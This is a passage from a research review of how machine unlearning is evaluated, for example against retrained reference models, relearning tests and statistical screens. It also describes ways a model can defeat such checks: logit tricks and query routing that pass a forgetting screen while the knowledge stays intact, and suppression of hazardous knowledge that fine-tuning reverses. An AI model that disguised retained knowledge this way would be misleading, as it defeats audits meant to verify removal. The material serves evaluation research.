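The first retrained model answers "a professional videographer" about 30% of the time. After NPO, the probability of that answer is about one in 80 billion. The retrained models were never trained on text about this family, but they were trained on thousands of confident answers about other invented authors, so they respond in the same form and name a profession. Their answers also overlap considerably across seeds.

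The unlearned models behaved quite differently from the retrained one. The gradient ascent model repeated a single word. The NPO model produced rambling sentences, such as one about the role of a hairdresser. The DPO model sometimes replied that its understanding didn't cover the subject. That reply had a negative log-likelihood of 9.9 under the DPO model and 72 under the retrained one.

A model that only lacks certain knowledge still behaves normally in other ways, including answering in sentences. If it produces gibberish after unlearning, the method has damaged that general behavior. If it refuses to answer, the method has taught it a new behavior. Either response can reveal the deletion. For example, if a model answers questions about 199 authors but refuses or produces gibberish when asked about the 200th, an observer can tell which author the method was meant to remove.

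In TOFU, a model retrained without the data guesses instead of refusing because every training answer is a confident statement. If the fine-tuning had included many examples of declining to discuss unknown people, the retrained model would probably decline too.

Scores that aren't compared with a retrained model's can reward the wrong behaviour. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat lower values as better on three of TOFU's scores: the probability of the true answer, the word overlap between that answer and the model's reply, and a truth ratio reversed so that 0 is best. A model that answered by repeating "always" scored a perfect 0 on all three.

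In their other example, the answer to be forgotten said that an author writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English." The scores had dropped from 0.98, 1.00 and 0.63 to 0.06, 0.20 and 0.34, which suggests forgetting, but the model still revealed that she writes in English.

Li and colleagues trace this to the rule that probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives the trained wording 80%, a paraphrase 10% and everything else 10%. If unlearning cuts the trained wording to 8% and the rest keeps its proportions, the paraphrase rises to 46%. In practice, they argue, most of the freed probability goes to answers that were already likely, which tend to mean the same thing as the trained wording.

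The mechanism is plausible, but the example is weaker evidence than it looks, because English is an easy guess that a model might make without ever having read about this author. Only a retrained model's answers would show how often that happens.

### Painting styles

Cho and colleagues found the same pattern in image-generating models. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of pictures showing ordinary objects in 50 artistic styles. The retrained models went through the same fine-tuning without Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. The benchmark's usual measure is a removal score, the share of images in which a separate classifier fails to recognise the unwanted style. The results for Monet were as follows.

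| Model | Removal score | FADE from the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 84.4 |
| Unlearned with EDiff | 99% | 334.7 |
| Unlearned with ESD | 100% | 180.9 |
| Unlearned with SalUn | 74% | 214.6 |
| Unlearned with SHS | 77% | 171.6 |
| Second retrained model | 100% | 0.27 |

EDiff and ESD match the retrained model's removal score almost exactly, but both ended up more than twice as far from the retrained model as the original model was. The classifier only detects whether a picture looks like a Monet, so models that produce very different non-Monet pictures can get the same score.

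When Cho and colleagues prompted retrained models for a Van Gogh, the images had a wrong but recognisable style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy patterns in the background, regardless of the training seed. EDiff and ESD teach a model to ignore the name of the style, so models unlearned with these methods produced images with no particular style. Someone could therefore find out which artist a developer had removed by prompting for each artist in turn and looking for the plain image.

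There are two reasons for some caution about the exact numbers. First, calculating the probability of an image takes too much computation, so Cho and colleagues estimate FADE from how well each model removes noise from pictures. This assumes that the estimation error is similar for both models, which may not hold if one is badly damaged. Second, the retrained models lack these styles only in the fine-tuning data. Stable Diffusion was almost certainly trained on real paintings by all three artists before that, so the baseline shows the effect of leaving out one collection of pictures, which is a smaller change than removing the artists' work from all of the training data.

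### A retrained model for one score and not for others

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) combine the two approaches in one benchmark, *MUSE*. They tested eight unlearning methods on language models with 7 billion parameters, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. For one score, they gave the model the opening of a passage it was meant to forget and measured how closely it reproduced the rest. For another, they asked questions about the passage and measured the word overlap between the model's answers and the true ones. The best result on both scores is zero, and neither is calculated using a retrained model.

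The privacy score does contain one. An attacker tries to tell the forget set from similar texts that the model never trained on, by how surprising the model finds them. The AUC summarises the result as a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the attacker can only guess. The score is

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

Suppose the retrained model's AUC is 0.5. An unlearned model that still assigns too high a probability to the forgotten texts might have an AUC of 0.2, which gives a score of −0.6. One that assigns them an abnormally low probability might have an AUC of 0.9, which gives +0.8. Both results reveal that the texts were once in the training data, and the ideal score is 0. Comparing against the retrained model also corrects for chance differences between the forgotten articles and the others. If the forgotten articles happen to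 cover odder subjects, even a model that was never trained on them will assign them a lower probability.

Most of the eight methods reduced the scores for remembering passages and facts, to varying degrees, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. NPO was among the most effective at removing passages and facts but often failed the privacy test.

The benchmark's two standards can also conflict. Lee and colleagues write that an unlearned model should ideally match a retrained one on any measure, but also that it should be unable to answer questions about the forget set. In the Harry Potter test, the retain set consists of articles about the books from a fan encyclopedia. A retrained model could use what it learned from these articles to answer many questions about the plot, so an unlearned model that scored zero would score lower than the retrained one, as in the invented quiz.

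### Comparisons inside the network

In the audit by Khan and colleagues, most of the 170 unlearned models that stayed usable were closer than the original model to the retrained reference in quiz scores but farther from it in activations. Only 11 were closer in activations, none by more than 2.2%. The median model was 13 to 31% farther away, depending on the base model and question collection.

This distance tends to grow with any edit, but Khan and colleagues also compared answers to test questions that weren't used in training or unlearning. Models that scored lower on the forget set matched the retrained model's answers to these questions less often. This was also true among the usable models, so severe damage cannot fully explain it.

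A careless experiment can easily spoil the baseline. One question collection had 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions, because most appeared several times with the options reordered. A random split would have left copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set, and the "retrained" model would have trained on them. In another benchmark, the original model answered 18.9% of the forget questions correctly and the retrained model 6.2%. This gap was too small to rank unlearning methods, so the researchers excluded the benchmark.

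Khan and colleagues could measure distances between activations directly because all the models they compared were fine-tuned versions of the same network. Networks that start from different random weights store similar information in different units. Yong and colleagues instead use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which depends only on how a network arranges a set of images relative to one another. For n images, each network gives an n-by-n table of how similar its internal representations of every pair are. With K and L as the two tables after centring,

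CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the denominator corrects for the overall size of each table. The ratio is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Yong and colleagues trained ten image classifiers without one of ten classes and calculated each model's average centered kernel alignment (CKA) with those ten classifiers. They also trained an eleventh classifier as a control.

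| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | Accuracy on retain set | CKA on forgotten class | CKA on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| Eleventh retrained model | 0% | 98.7% | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.087 | 0.786 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.627 | 0.915 |

All four unlearned models are similar to the retrained one in accuracy. But on images of the forgotten class, SCRUB and Amnesiac were less similar to the retrained models than the original was. SSD closed about a tenth of the gap between the original and the control. POUR-P, which was designed to change internal representations, closed about a fifth.

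Variation among retrained models can't explain this. On the forgotten class, the CKA between pairs of retrained models ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84, and the control fell inside that range. Yong and colleagues applied six such measures to seven unlearning methods. Every method fell outside the normal range on all six, except that POUR-P was inconclusive on two measures of the retain set. They treat the test as one-sided because a model inside the range might still differ in ways these measures miss.

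Two of the measures compare the direction in which a model's average representation moved from the original's with the direction it moved under retraining. A value of 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. On the forgotten class, SCRUB scored 0.93 and the control 0.96. On the retain set, SCRUB scored −0.28 and the control 0.54, so SCRUB had shifted the remaining classes in a way that retraining would not. The high values on the forgotten class are less impressive than they look, because starting from the same original model by itself makes the directions somewhat alike.

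An unlearned model can differ from a retrained one even when no knowledge of the forgotten class remains. Yong and colleagues trained the models further on five images of the forgotten class. Models unlearned with SSD reached 90% accuracy on that class in 25 to 35 passes, while only seven of the ten retrained models reached it, in 44 to 48 passes. This suggests that SSD had left some knowledge of the class in place. But Amnesiac, which had by far the lowest similarity in the table, never recovered within the time allowed. Its representations were unlike a retrained model's because the method had scrambled them.

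*Are We Truly Forgetting?* applies CKA on a larger scale, to the removal of 100 random classes from a network trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. Pseudo-labelling, one of the methods that best matched the retrained model's accuracy, gives each forgotten image the label of the most likely remaining class. On a separate collection of household objects, the resulting model's CKA with the retrained model was 0.916, only slightly above the original model's 0.898 with no unlearning. A network learns most of the same visual features from the 900 remaining classes, so removing 100 at random changes little inside it.

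Every method in the paper stayed closer to the original model than to the retrained one, though a method could move partway toward the retrained model and still be closer to the original. The researchers also let several methods change only the network's last layer, which turns features into labels. The results were much the same as when the methods could change the whole network, so these methods had mostly relabelled the old features.

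To make the baseline more informative, the researchers then removed the classes most similar to the objects in the test collection. With no close substitutes left, the retrained model differed more from the original. As they removed more of these classes, pseudo-labelling kept its high accuracy score, but its similarity to the retrained model declined. They caution that CKA suits the removal of whole classes and is too coarse to detect the loss of a single image.

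### What researchers can afford to retrain

All these results depend on a reference model that was feasible to train, and none of the experiments involved retraining a large language model from scratch. TOFU, UnlearnCanvas and the audit by Khan and colleagues repeat only a fine-tuning stage, which in the audit meant training on 900 questions with a single graphics card. The texts in each half of MUSE come to fewer than 3 million tokens. The competition used a small classifier. Even the ImageNet network took more than three days to retrain, compared with half an hour for pseudo-labelling.

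It is unclear how well these findings apply to what a model learns in its main training. Khan and colleagues suggest that knowledge from fine-tuning may be easier to remove, but Yu and colleagues' models forgot the most recently learned material slowest. Facts in the main training data also tend to appear in many documents, whereas TOFU is designed to represent a private person who appears in only one.

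Triantafillou and colleagues point out that if a developer must train hundreds of models to find out whether unlearning worked, it would take less computation to retrain once and skip the unlearning. Training that many models is worthwhile only if a method that passes on one problem can be trusted on others. When the researchers applied the leading competition entries to a dataset of handwritten characters with little or no retuning, only some still outperformed the older methods.

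## Tests of forgetting that do without a retrained model

When retraining takes too much compute, researchers measure forgetting against a substitute for the retrained model, such as a fixed number or a different model. A third option is to use the unlearned model's own results on material it never trained on.

### Chance accuracy on hazardous questions

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions are a proxy because they cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind but leave out the most sensitive details. An unlearning method should lower a model's score on these questions and leave its general abilities intact. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, though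 one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

Random guessing scores 25%, and researchers often treat that as the target. *SAUL* (2026) tunes every method until accuracy is close to 25%, then compares what else the model has lost. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, three of the methods left the model at about 54%, while one designed to resist relearning left it at 41%. This is a fair way to compare damage if 25% is the right target.

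*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) explicitly uses 25% as a stand-in for the retrained model's score and measures progress as the share of the distance from the original score to 25% that a method covers. The original model scored 44.0% on the cybersecurity questions. One method lowered this to 28.9%, 79% of the way to 25%, and an addition to that method lowered it to 26.0%, or 95% of the way. The paper calls these progress figures conservative because a retrained model would probably score at least 25%.

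They are conservative only until the score passes the retrained model's. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a check by hand of 128 of the cybersecurity questions, which found 20 that test harmless knowledge. A model without the hazardous text could still answer some of those. If it guessed on the other 108 and got 58% of the 20 right, which was the original model's accuracy on the whole test, it would score

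(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 ≈ 0.30

If it got all 20 right, it would score 37%. The same calculation for a model that starts at 44% gives a floor of 28%. With that floor, about two thirds of the drop from 28.9% to 26.0% is overshoot. The floor for the biology questions is also uncertain because O'Brien and colleagues found a longest-answer shortcut.

### A fall from the original score

*RWKU* (2024) tests whether models can forget 200 famous people. Its 13,131 test prompts include fill-in-the-blank prompts, direct questions and adversarial prompts designed to draw the knowledge out. The researchers kept only queries that widely used open models could already answer. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) explains that replies are scored by their word overlap with the true answer. A lower score on the forget set is better, and questions about neighbouring knowledge check whether unlearning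 has damaged it.

The baseline here is the original model, and the implied target is zero. Deciding what data to use for a retrained model would be hard, because facts about a famous actor also appear on pages about films, co-stars and awards.

Ranking unlearning methods by how little knowledge remains can be misleading, as results on TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors, show. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) gave eight methods a forgetting score that rises as knowledge falls. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, scored highest, at 0.97, while the retrained model scored only 0.31. SimNPO came closest to the retrained model, at 0.32, but a ranking by forgetting alone would put it sixth out of eight.

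### Similarity to an untrained model

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, introduced the Bad Teacher method together with a score called zero retrain forgetting, or ZRF. The score compares the unlearned model's predictions M(xᵢ) on each of n forgotten examples with the predictions T(xᵢ) of an untrained network:

ZRF = 1 − (1/n) · Σᵢ JS(M(xᵢ), T(xᵢ))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. It doesn't change if the two distributions are swapped, and it has an upper limit. A ZRF of 1 means that the unlearned model's predictions on the forgotten examples match the untrained network's.

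Chundawat and colleagues use the example of a classifier that must forget Boeing aircraft to show why an untrained network is a poor baseline for forgetting. A retrained model would still label most Boeings as aeroplanes, because it has learned what other aeroplanes look like. Yet a model that gave "aeroplane", "mushroom" and "sea" equal probability would score a perfect 1 against the untrained network. Its output would also reveal the deletion, because it would still classify other unfamiliar aeroplanes sensibly.

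They therefore say the ideal score is the retrained model's, whatever that is, and suggest estimating it from the unlearned model's ZRF on ordinary test images. Their results show why the warning matters. They trained classifiers on 20 broad classes, each made up of narrower ones, and used Bad Teacher to remove one narrow class at a time.

| Forgotten images | Accuracy: original | Retrained | Bad Teacher | ZRF: original | Retrained | Bad Teacher |
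|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 82% | 3% | 2% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Baby | 93% | 82% | 77% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Sea | 97% | 83% | 84% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The retrained model still put 83% of the sea images in the right broad class. Bad Teacher's accuracy was within a point of that, but its ZRF was far higher than the retrained model's. It usually still ranked the right class first, but with much less confidence. A membership inference attack gave the forgotten sea images a 0.88 probability of having been in the retrained model's training data, although they had not been. For Bad Teacher the figure was 0.42. Bad Teacher therefore overshot the retrained model on this measure as well as on ZRF, although Chundawat and colleagues count a lower figure as better.

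Output checks can miss what this kind of training does inside a network. The adapted Bad Teacher passed those checks in *RULER*, but when the forget set was 1% of the data, it moved the forgotten records further from the retain set in the network's internal representations than any of four other methods did.

*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* builds its training target using inputs that the model never trained on, which better show what ignorance looks like. The original model's predictions on these inputs resemble how a competent model handles unfamiliar data, even though the forget set still influences the original model.

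### Relearning tests and their control

In a relearning test, researchers briefly train the unlearned model on the forgotten material and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. Fast recovery suggests that the method hid the knowledge without removing it, unless the material is easy to learn from scratch. For example, an unlearned model might get back to 70% on a quiz after 50 training steps. That is strong evidence of hidden knowledge if a model that never had the material needs 500 steps to reach 70%, but weak evidence if it needs only 55.

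Chundawat and colleagues also say that a model's relearning time can be interpreted only by comparison with a retrained model's. A sound relearning test therefore needs the retrained model it was meant to do without, or a good substitute. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) notes that some earlier studies timed relearning in seconds, and proposes measuring the delay in convergence instead. This is an improvement, because seconds depend on the computer, but a delay can still be judged long only against a baseline.

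The accuracy a model starts from also affects the comparison. Suppose relearning raises one model's accuracy from 25% to 50% and another's from 40% to 55%. The second gains less but ends up more accurate. To account for this, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) saves a checkpoint after every pass of unlearning and compares methods at checkpoints with nearly the same accuracy on the forget set.

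The test may also teach the model something new. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that training on the retain set alone can teach a model about a forget set it has never seen. It also found that recovery varied a lot with the format of the relearning data, and tended to need fewer examples when the format matched the one used in unlearning. In *BLUR* (2025), even loosely related text partly reversed unlearning, and text that overlapped more with the forget set did so more effectively. Giving exactly the same training to a model that was never exposed to the forget set separates what the test taught from what was already there.

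Dorna and colleagues build this control into a formula. Let m be a measure of knowledge between 0 and 1. Their relearning score is

R = min(1, rise in m for the retrained model / rise in m for the unlearned model)

If training on the forget set raises the retrained model from 0.10 to 0.40 and the unlearned model from 0.10 to 0.70, R is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The unlearned model gained twice as much as the retrained model, which was learning the material for the first time.

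They used the formula to judge 12 measures of forgetting, not the unlearning methods. A measure does badly if it indicates that models have forgotten but its readings then rebound faster than they do for a retrained model. They began with about 400 unlearned versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and dropped those that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness or had not forgotten enough according to the measure being judged.

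| Measure | Relearning score | Telling apart models trained with and without the data |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Word overlap with the answer | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Truth ratio | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| Probability of a paraphrase | 0.98 | 0.71 |

The last column is an AUC, so 0.5 is chance level. Extraction strength, which reflects how readily a model completes a training answer from its opening, did best overall. The probability of a paraphrase had the best relearning score of the 12 measures but was the worst at the more basic task of detecting whether a model had trained on the data.

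The cap at 1 makes the test one-sided. A model that relearns more slowly than the retrained one scores 1, even if it is slow because unlearning damaged it. The scrambled Amnesiac classifier that Yong and colleagues tested would have passed this test.

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, use a similar ratio, but without the cap and with the unlearned model in the numerator. They removed the digit 1 from image generators trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), and the faces labelled male from generators trained on celebrity faces (CelebA). Their control models were trained only on the retain set. They then trained every model for 50 steps on 20 forgotten images and used a classifier to measure how much the share of forgotten-class images in its output had changed. A ratio of 1 means that the unlearned model changed as much as the control.

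| Method | MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | – |
| Gradient ascent alternating with training on the retain set | 0.32 | – |
| Feature unlearning | 0.26 | 1.44 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| UNO | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| UNO-S | 0.29 | 1.53 |

Every unlearned model recovered less than the control on the digits, but the same methods produced models that recovered more than the control on the faces. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the methods successfully unlearned the digit but left information about the male faces in the model.

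The slow relearning on digits could also be a sign of damage. Gradient ascent clearly did damage the model, since its images were no longer recognisable. The authors' reading is more plausible for UNO and gradient surgery, which kept image quality close to the original's. The numbers are also rough. Each comes from one run and 128 generated images, and all the ratios for a dataset share one control, so an unusually slow control would raise them all. The contrast between the datasets is probably too large to be explained this way, but the claim that the face models recovered faster than the control is less secure.

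### Models trained on filtered text

For hazardous knowledge, the most direct control is a model that was never trained on the hazardous text, like O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Their suppressed models had undergone circuit breaking, which disrupts a network's internal processing of harmful examples.

During fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens of biology text related to threats, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models treated with existing suppression methods. The filtered models are the control in this relearning test because they were learning the material for the first time. The suppressed models recovered it much faster, so they must have kept some of it.

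Another experiment gives clearer evidence of this. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles chosen because it is unrelated to the hazardous topics. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. The training text couldn't have taught either kind of model the answers, so the suppressed models must already have contained the knowledge they recovered.

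The filtered models also show how an otherwise capable model behaves when it lacks knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues included a paper's abstract that contained the answer to a question, the filtered models used it and did well. With circuit breaking added, the models did badly even when given the abstract. A model that only lacks a fact can still use it when it is provided, so a suppressed model that can't use the abstract has lost more than the knowledge.

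A filtered model is only an approximate baseline. The stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training data. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, so the models also lack some harmless biology, and any hazardous text with fewer than two of the listed terms stayed in. They repeated a little of the remaining text to keep the amount of training equal. Each model also required a full training run on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues have released the models, so other researchers can use them as controls without training their own, but only for methods applied to the matching unfiltered model.

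### Invented facts in nine models

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, made the problem small enough to retrain every model, and then checked whether tests that do without retraining give the right answer. They used nonce facts, which link made-up names and words that no model could have met before. Their nine open models came from five families and had between 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. With five random seeds for each, this gave 45 combinations, which they call cells. The procedure in each cell was as follows:

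1. The published model serves as the pre-exposure checkpoint.
2. The researchers continue its training on four forget facts and four retain facts, mixed with Wikipedia text. This produces the original model.
3. They repeat the same training without the forget facts, which gives the retrained model.
4. They apply several unlearning methods to the original model at different settings, which gives 16 or 20 candidates per cell and 820 in total.

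Because the test includes retain facts, reverting to the checkpoint does not automatically give the best result. Reverting removes the forget facts, but the loss on the retain facts (the negative log-likelihood, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural) is then 6.6 nats, compared with 2.4 for the retrained model.

Yang and Yeung first examined a common test that does use the retrained model, which measures how closely a candidate's predictions match the retrained model's on the wordings used in training. On new paraphrases of the forget facts, candidates that this test rated adequate still had losses 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher. Cho and colleagues found the opposite case, where the model matched on paraphrases but still knew the original wording, so even with the right baseline, a test can miss knowledge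 that appears only under wordings it doesn't include.

### A screen anchored to the checkpoint

Their alternative needs only the checkpoint, the candidate and some probes, which are facts that no model has learned. For each forget fact, they subtract the checkpoint's loss on held-out paraphrases from the candidate's. They do the same for 16 probes of the same type. If the candidate has really forgotten, the two sets of differences should look alike.

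Suppose, as an invented example, that the checkpoint's loss is 9.0 on a forget fact and 8.0 on a probe, and that the candidate's losses are 6.0 and 7.5. Subtracting the checkpoint's losses from the candidate's gives −3.0 and −0.5, so the candidate's loss on the forget fact is lower than the probe would predict for a fact it doesn't know. If the unlearning method had also damaged the model and added 2 nats to every loss, the differences would be −1.0 and +1.5. The gap between them would still be 2.5, so general damage would not be mistaken for forgetting. Subtracting the checkpoint's loss also corrects for some facts being harder to begin with.

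A rank test then checks whether the forget facts' differences are significantly lower than the probes'. The number of probes limits what this test can find. With m forget facts and n probes, the smallest possible p-value is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. Testing K candidates at the 5% level, with a correction for making many comparisons, requires

(number of ways to choose m from m + n) ≥ K / 0.05

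For 20 candidates, the right side of the inequality is 400, but four forget facts and four probes allow only 70 arrangements. The test therefore could not reject any candidate, however much the candidate remembered, and it rejected none of the 820. With 16 probes there are 4,845 arrangements, and the test rejected 498. Adding probes takes little compute because they need no training.

Yang and Yeung then tested the screen on models whose true state they knew, using paraphrases they had set aside and scored only once. The screen rejected the original model in all 45 cells and accepted the retrained model in 44. In an earlier check with other paraphrases, it accepted the retrained model in 43.

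This is strong evidence that the screen can detect knowledge that a method has left easy to access. Passing it is much weaker evidence of forgetting, because the screen flags only losses that are too low. Of the 322 candidates that passed, only 28% had differences for the forget facts within 0.93 nats of those for the probes.

Someone who knows how the test works can also defeat it. Yang and Yeung took the original model and subtracted 10 from its logits for the tokens of the answers it was supposed to forget. The model still passed the screen in 28 of 45 cells, although its knowledge was intact. A further check for losses that are too high caught most of these, but in 12 cells the model passed every test that used only its outputs. A relearning test should catch these, since Yang and Yeung expect such a model to recover the answers at once.

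A second disguise sent any question naming a forgotten subject to the checkpoint and all other questions to the original model. The screen rejected it in 35 cells because the differences on the forget facts didn't match those on the probes. The forget facts' differences were exactly zero, since the checkpoint was being compared with itself, while training had shifted the original model's losses on the probes.

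### Thresholds that the retrained model fails

Yang and Yeung had also planned to certify candidates with two fixed thresholds. The first was a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the retain facts. The second applied to a round trip, in which they trained a candidate on the forget facts again and measured its KL divergence from the original model on retain facts and general text. They required a total divergence of at most 0.5, because a properly unlearned model should return to roughly the original after this training.

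Only three of the 820 candidates passed the screen and both thresholds, but this is weak evidence against the methods because the retrained model itself failed in 44 of 45 cells. It met the retain threshold in 11 cells and the round-trip threshold in 7. Even the original model, which had trained on the retain facts, met the retain threshold in only 4 cells, because its median loss on those facts was 1.20. Training the original model further on facts it already knew also moved it more than 0.5 away from itself in 31 cells. The thresholds were too strict for the task, and only running the retrained model through the test revealed this.

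Replication noise is part of the difficulty. Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining three times in one cell for each model family and compared the losses on individual facts. The 90th percentile of the differences ranged from 0.82 nats in the steadiest family to 2.92 in the Qwen models. For one fact in ten, two retrained Qwen models could give probabilities that differ by a factor of more than 18. A single tolerance for all models would therefore be too strict for some or too loose for others.

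They therefore set new thresholds for each family, based on the retrained model's own results and this noise. With these thresholds, 38 candidates passed, in 15 of the 45 cells. But 29 of the 38 were Qwen models, the family with the widest tolerance. When they applied the smallest tolerance to every family, only four candidates passed.

In the 15 cells, the candidates chosen this way were on average 0.80 nats from the retrained model on new paraphrases, compared with 5.17 nats for those chosen by closeness on the trained wordings. Yang and Yeung caution that the first figure is low partly because their procedure selects for it. The new thresholds also require a retrained model, so only the screen itself can be run without one.

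### Why guessable answers defeat the screen

The screen assumes that a retrained model would have as high a loss on the forget facts as on facts it was never taught. This holds for made-up words but fails on TOFU. Yang and Yeung applied the screen to Phi-1.5, a small language model fine-tuned on TOFU. The retrained model's loss was near 8 nats on new, never-learned questions but only about 0.5 to 2 on the forget set, because the style of the other authors' answers makes the forget-set answers easy to predict.

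A candidate that matched the retrained model would therefore appear to remember a great deal. The screen rejected all 16 candidates in each of three seeds because it required a level of ignorance that even retraining doesn't produce. It used 40 forget questions and 40 probes, so a lack of statistical power doesn't explain the rejections.

Yang and Yeung state this as a theorem. Let τ* be the retrained model's loss on the forget set. Let X be everything an evaluator can observe without that model, namely the candidates' losses on the forget set, the losses on never-learned probes and the round-trip results. A candidate is adequate if it is close enough to the retrained model and its loss on the forget set is at least τ*. Under two assumptions, a rule that always picks an adequate candidate exists if and only if X determines τ*.

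Two situations show why X must determine τ*. In one, a forgotten fact about where a person was born appears nowhere in the retain set. In the other, the retain set contains the fact that the person and a brother were born in the same town, along with the town's name. The retrained model's loss might be 8 in the first case and 1 in the second. If every observation in X is the same in both, the evaluator must pick the same candidate in both. The theorem assumes that no candidate is adequate in two situations like these, so the choice is wrong in at least one.

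For the other direction, suppose X does determine τ*. The evaluator discards candidates whose loss is below τ* and picks the one with the best round-trip result. This works because the theorem also assumes that, among the remaining candidates, the one with the best round-trip result is close to the retrained model. Yang and Yeung acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and this half of the proof depends mostly on it. The negative half is more useful because it shows that an evaluator who doesn't know how guessable the forgotten facts are can't make up for that by using the same observations more cleverly.

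The failure on TOFU may also depend on the choice of probes. Questions about newly invented authors, written in exactly TOFU's style, might be as easy to guess as the forget set and would then set a fairer threshold. They would not help with the birthplace, because the clue there is a specific statement in the retain set, not a general style.

Yang and Yeung propose a test of whether the retained material gives away the forgotten fact. They put the supporting evidence from the retain set in the checkpoint's prompt, measure its loss on the fact, and subtract the original model's loss. A large difference means that the retained material doesn't give the fact away, and a difference near zero means that it does. In an experiment with five levels of guessability and five seeds, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true figure, but it was off by 1.7 nats on average. The test requires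 knowing which retained documents contain the clues, and it didn't help to choose between candidates.

### A test based on statistical dependence

Comparison with unseen data also underlies a test for image classifiers in Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*. They reason that examples used in training have all shaped the same weights, so the network's responses to them should be related in a way that its responses to new examples are not. The evaluator splits a group of forgotten images into two random halves and calculates the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) from the activations:

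HSIC = Tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

K and L are n-by-n tables of how similar the activations are within each half, H centres the tables, and Tr adds up the diagonal. Apart from its scale, this is the numerator of CKA. The evaluator shuffles one half 200 times to get a distribution of values, then does the same for two reference groups, one from the retain set and one from images the model never trained on. If the forgotten images' distribution is closer to that of the unseen images than to that of the retained ones, the test classifies them as images the model was not trained on.

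Zhang and colleagues removed 10% of the training images from CIFAR-10 classifiers and tested 100 groups of 1,000 forgotten images.

| Model | Accuracy on forget set | Membership attack success | Groups judged not trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.3% | 0.30 | 94.0% |
| Random labels | 98.6% | 0.29 | 83.2% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 0.29 | 51.8% |
| Sparsity | 90.6% | 0.42 | 53.8% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 0.30 | 4.4% |

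The membership attack hardly separates Unroll from the retrained model, but on the new test almost every group still looks like training data after Unroll. Unroll's accuracy on the forget set, 6 points above the retrained model's, already suggested this. But the random-label method was 5 points above the retrained model and still did well on the new test, so accuracy and the new test measure different things. The figure for Sparsity means little, because on that model the test could not reliably distinguish known training images from unseen ones.

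It is less clear that the test works for the reason given. Statisticians normally pair data at random to see what values HSIC takes when there is no dependence. This test pairs the images at random from the start, so the result may reflect how tightly the activations cluster more than any link between particular images. The test could still be useful, since training may well change the clustering, but a method that altered the clustering for some other reason could produce a misleading result. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that general deterioration could look like unlearning on this test.

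The test also needs many examples. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect test, measures its accuracy on retrained models. With 5% of the data removed, F1 rose from 0.69 with groups of 400 images to 0.81 with groups of 2,000 for one CIFAR-10 network, and from 0.87 to 0.99 for another. The results also depend on the reference groups, and an unlucky random choice of them made the test unusable at one layer of one network. The test suits a developer who has deleted thousands of images at once and kept suitable reference images, but one person can't use it to check whether a model has forgotten a single photograph.

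## Which baseline fits which reason for forgetting

Someone who wants a model to forget may object to the use of certain data or to something the model says. The remedy for either is often called "unlearning", but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* distinguishes removal, which takes the influence of particular training data out of a model, from suppression, which keeps unwanted content out of its outputs.

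Removing the influence of data and suppressing an output can each succeed without the other. If a developer deletes every document that contains a certain phone number and retrains, the new model has still learned what phone numbers look like and may produce that one. An output filter can block the number while the documents still influence the weights, and the filter may need its own copy of the number to recognise it. A retrained model is the natural baseline for removal, but suppression needs a different standard, such as how often the number appears when people try hard to extract it.

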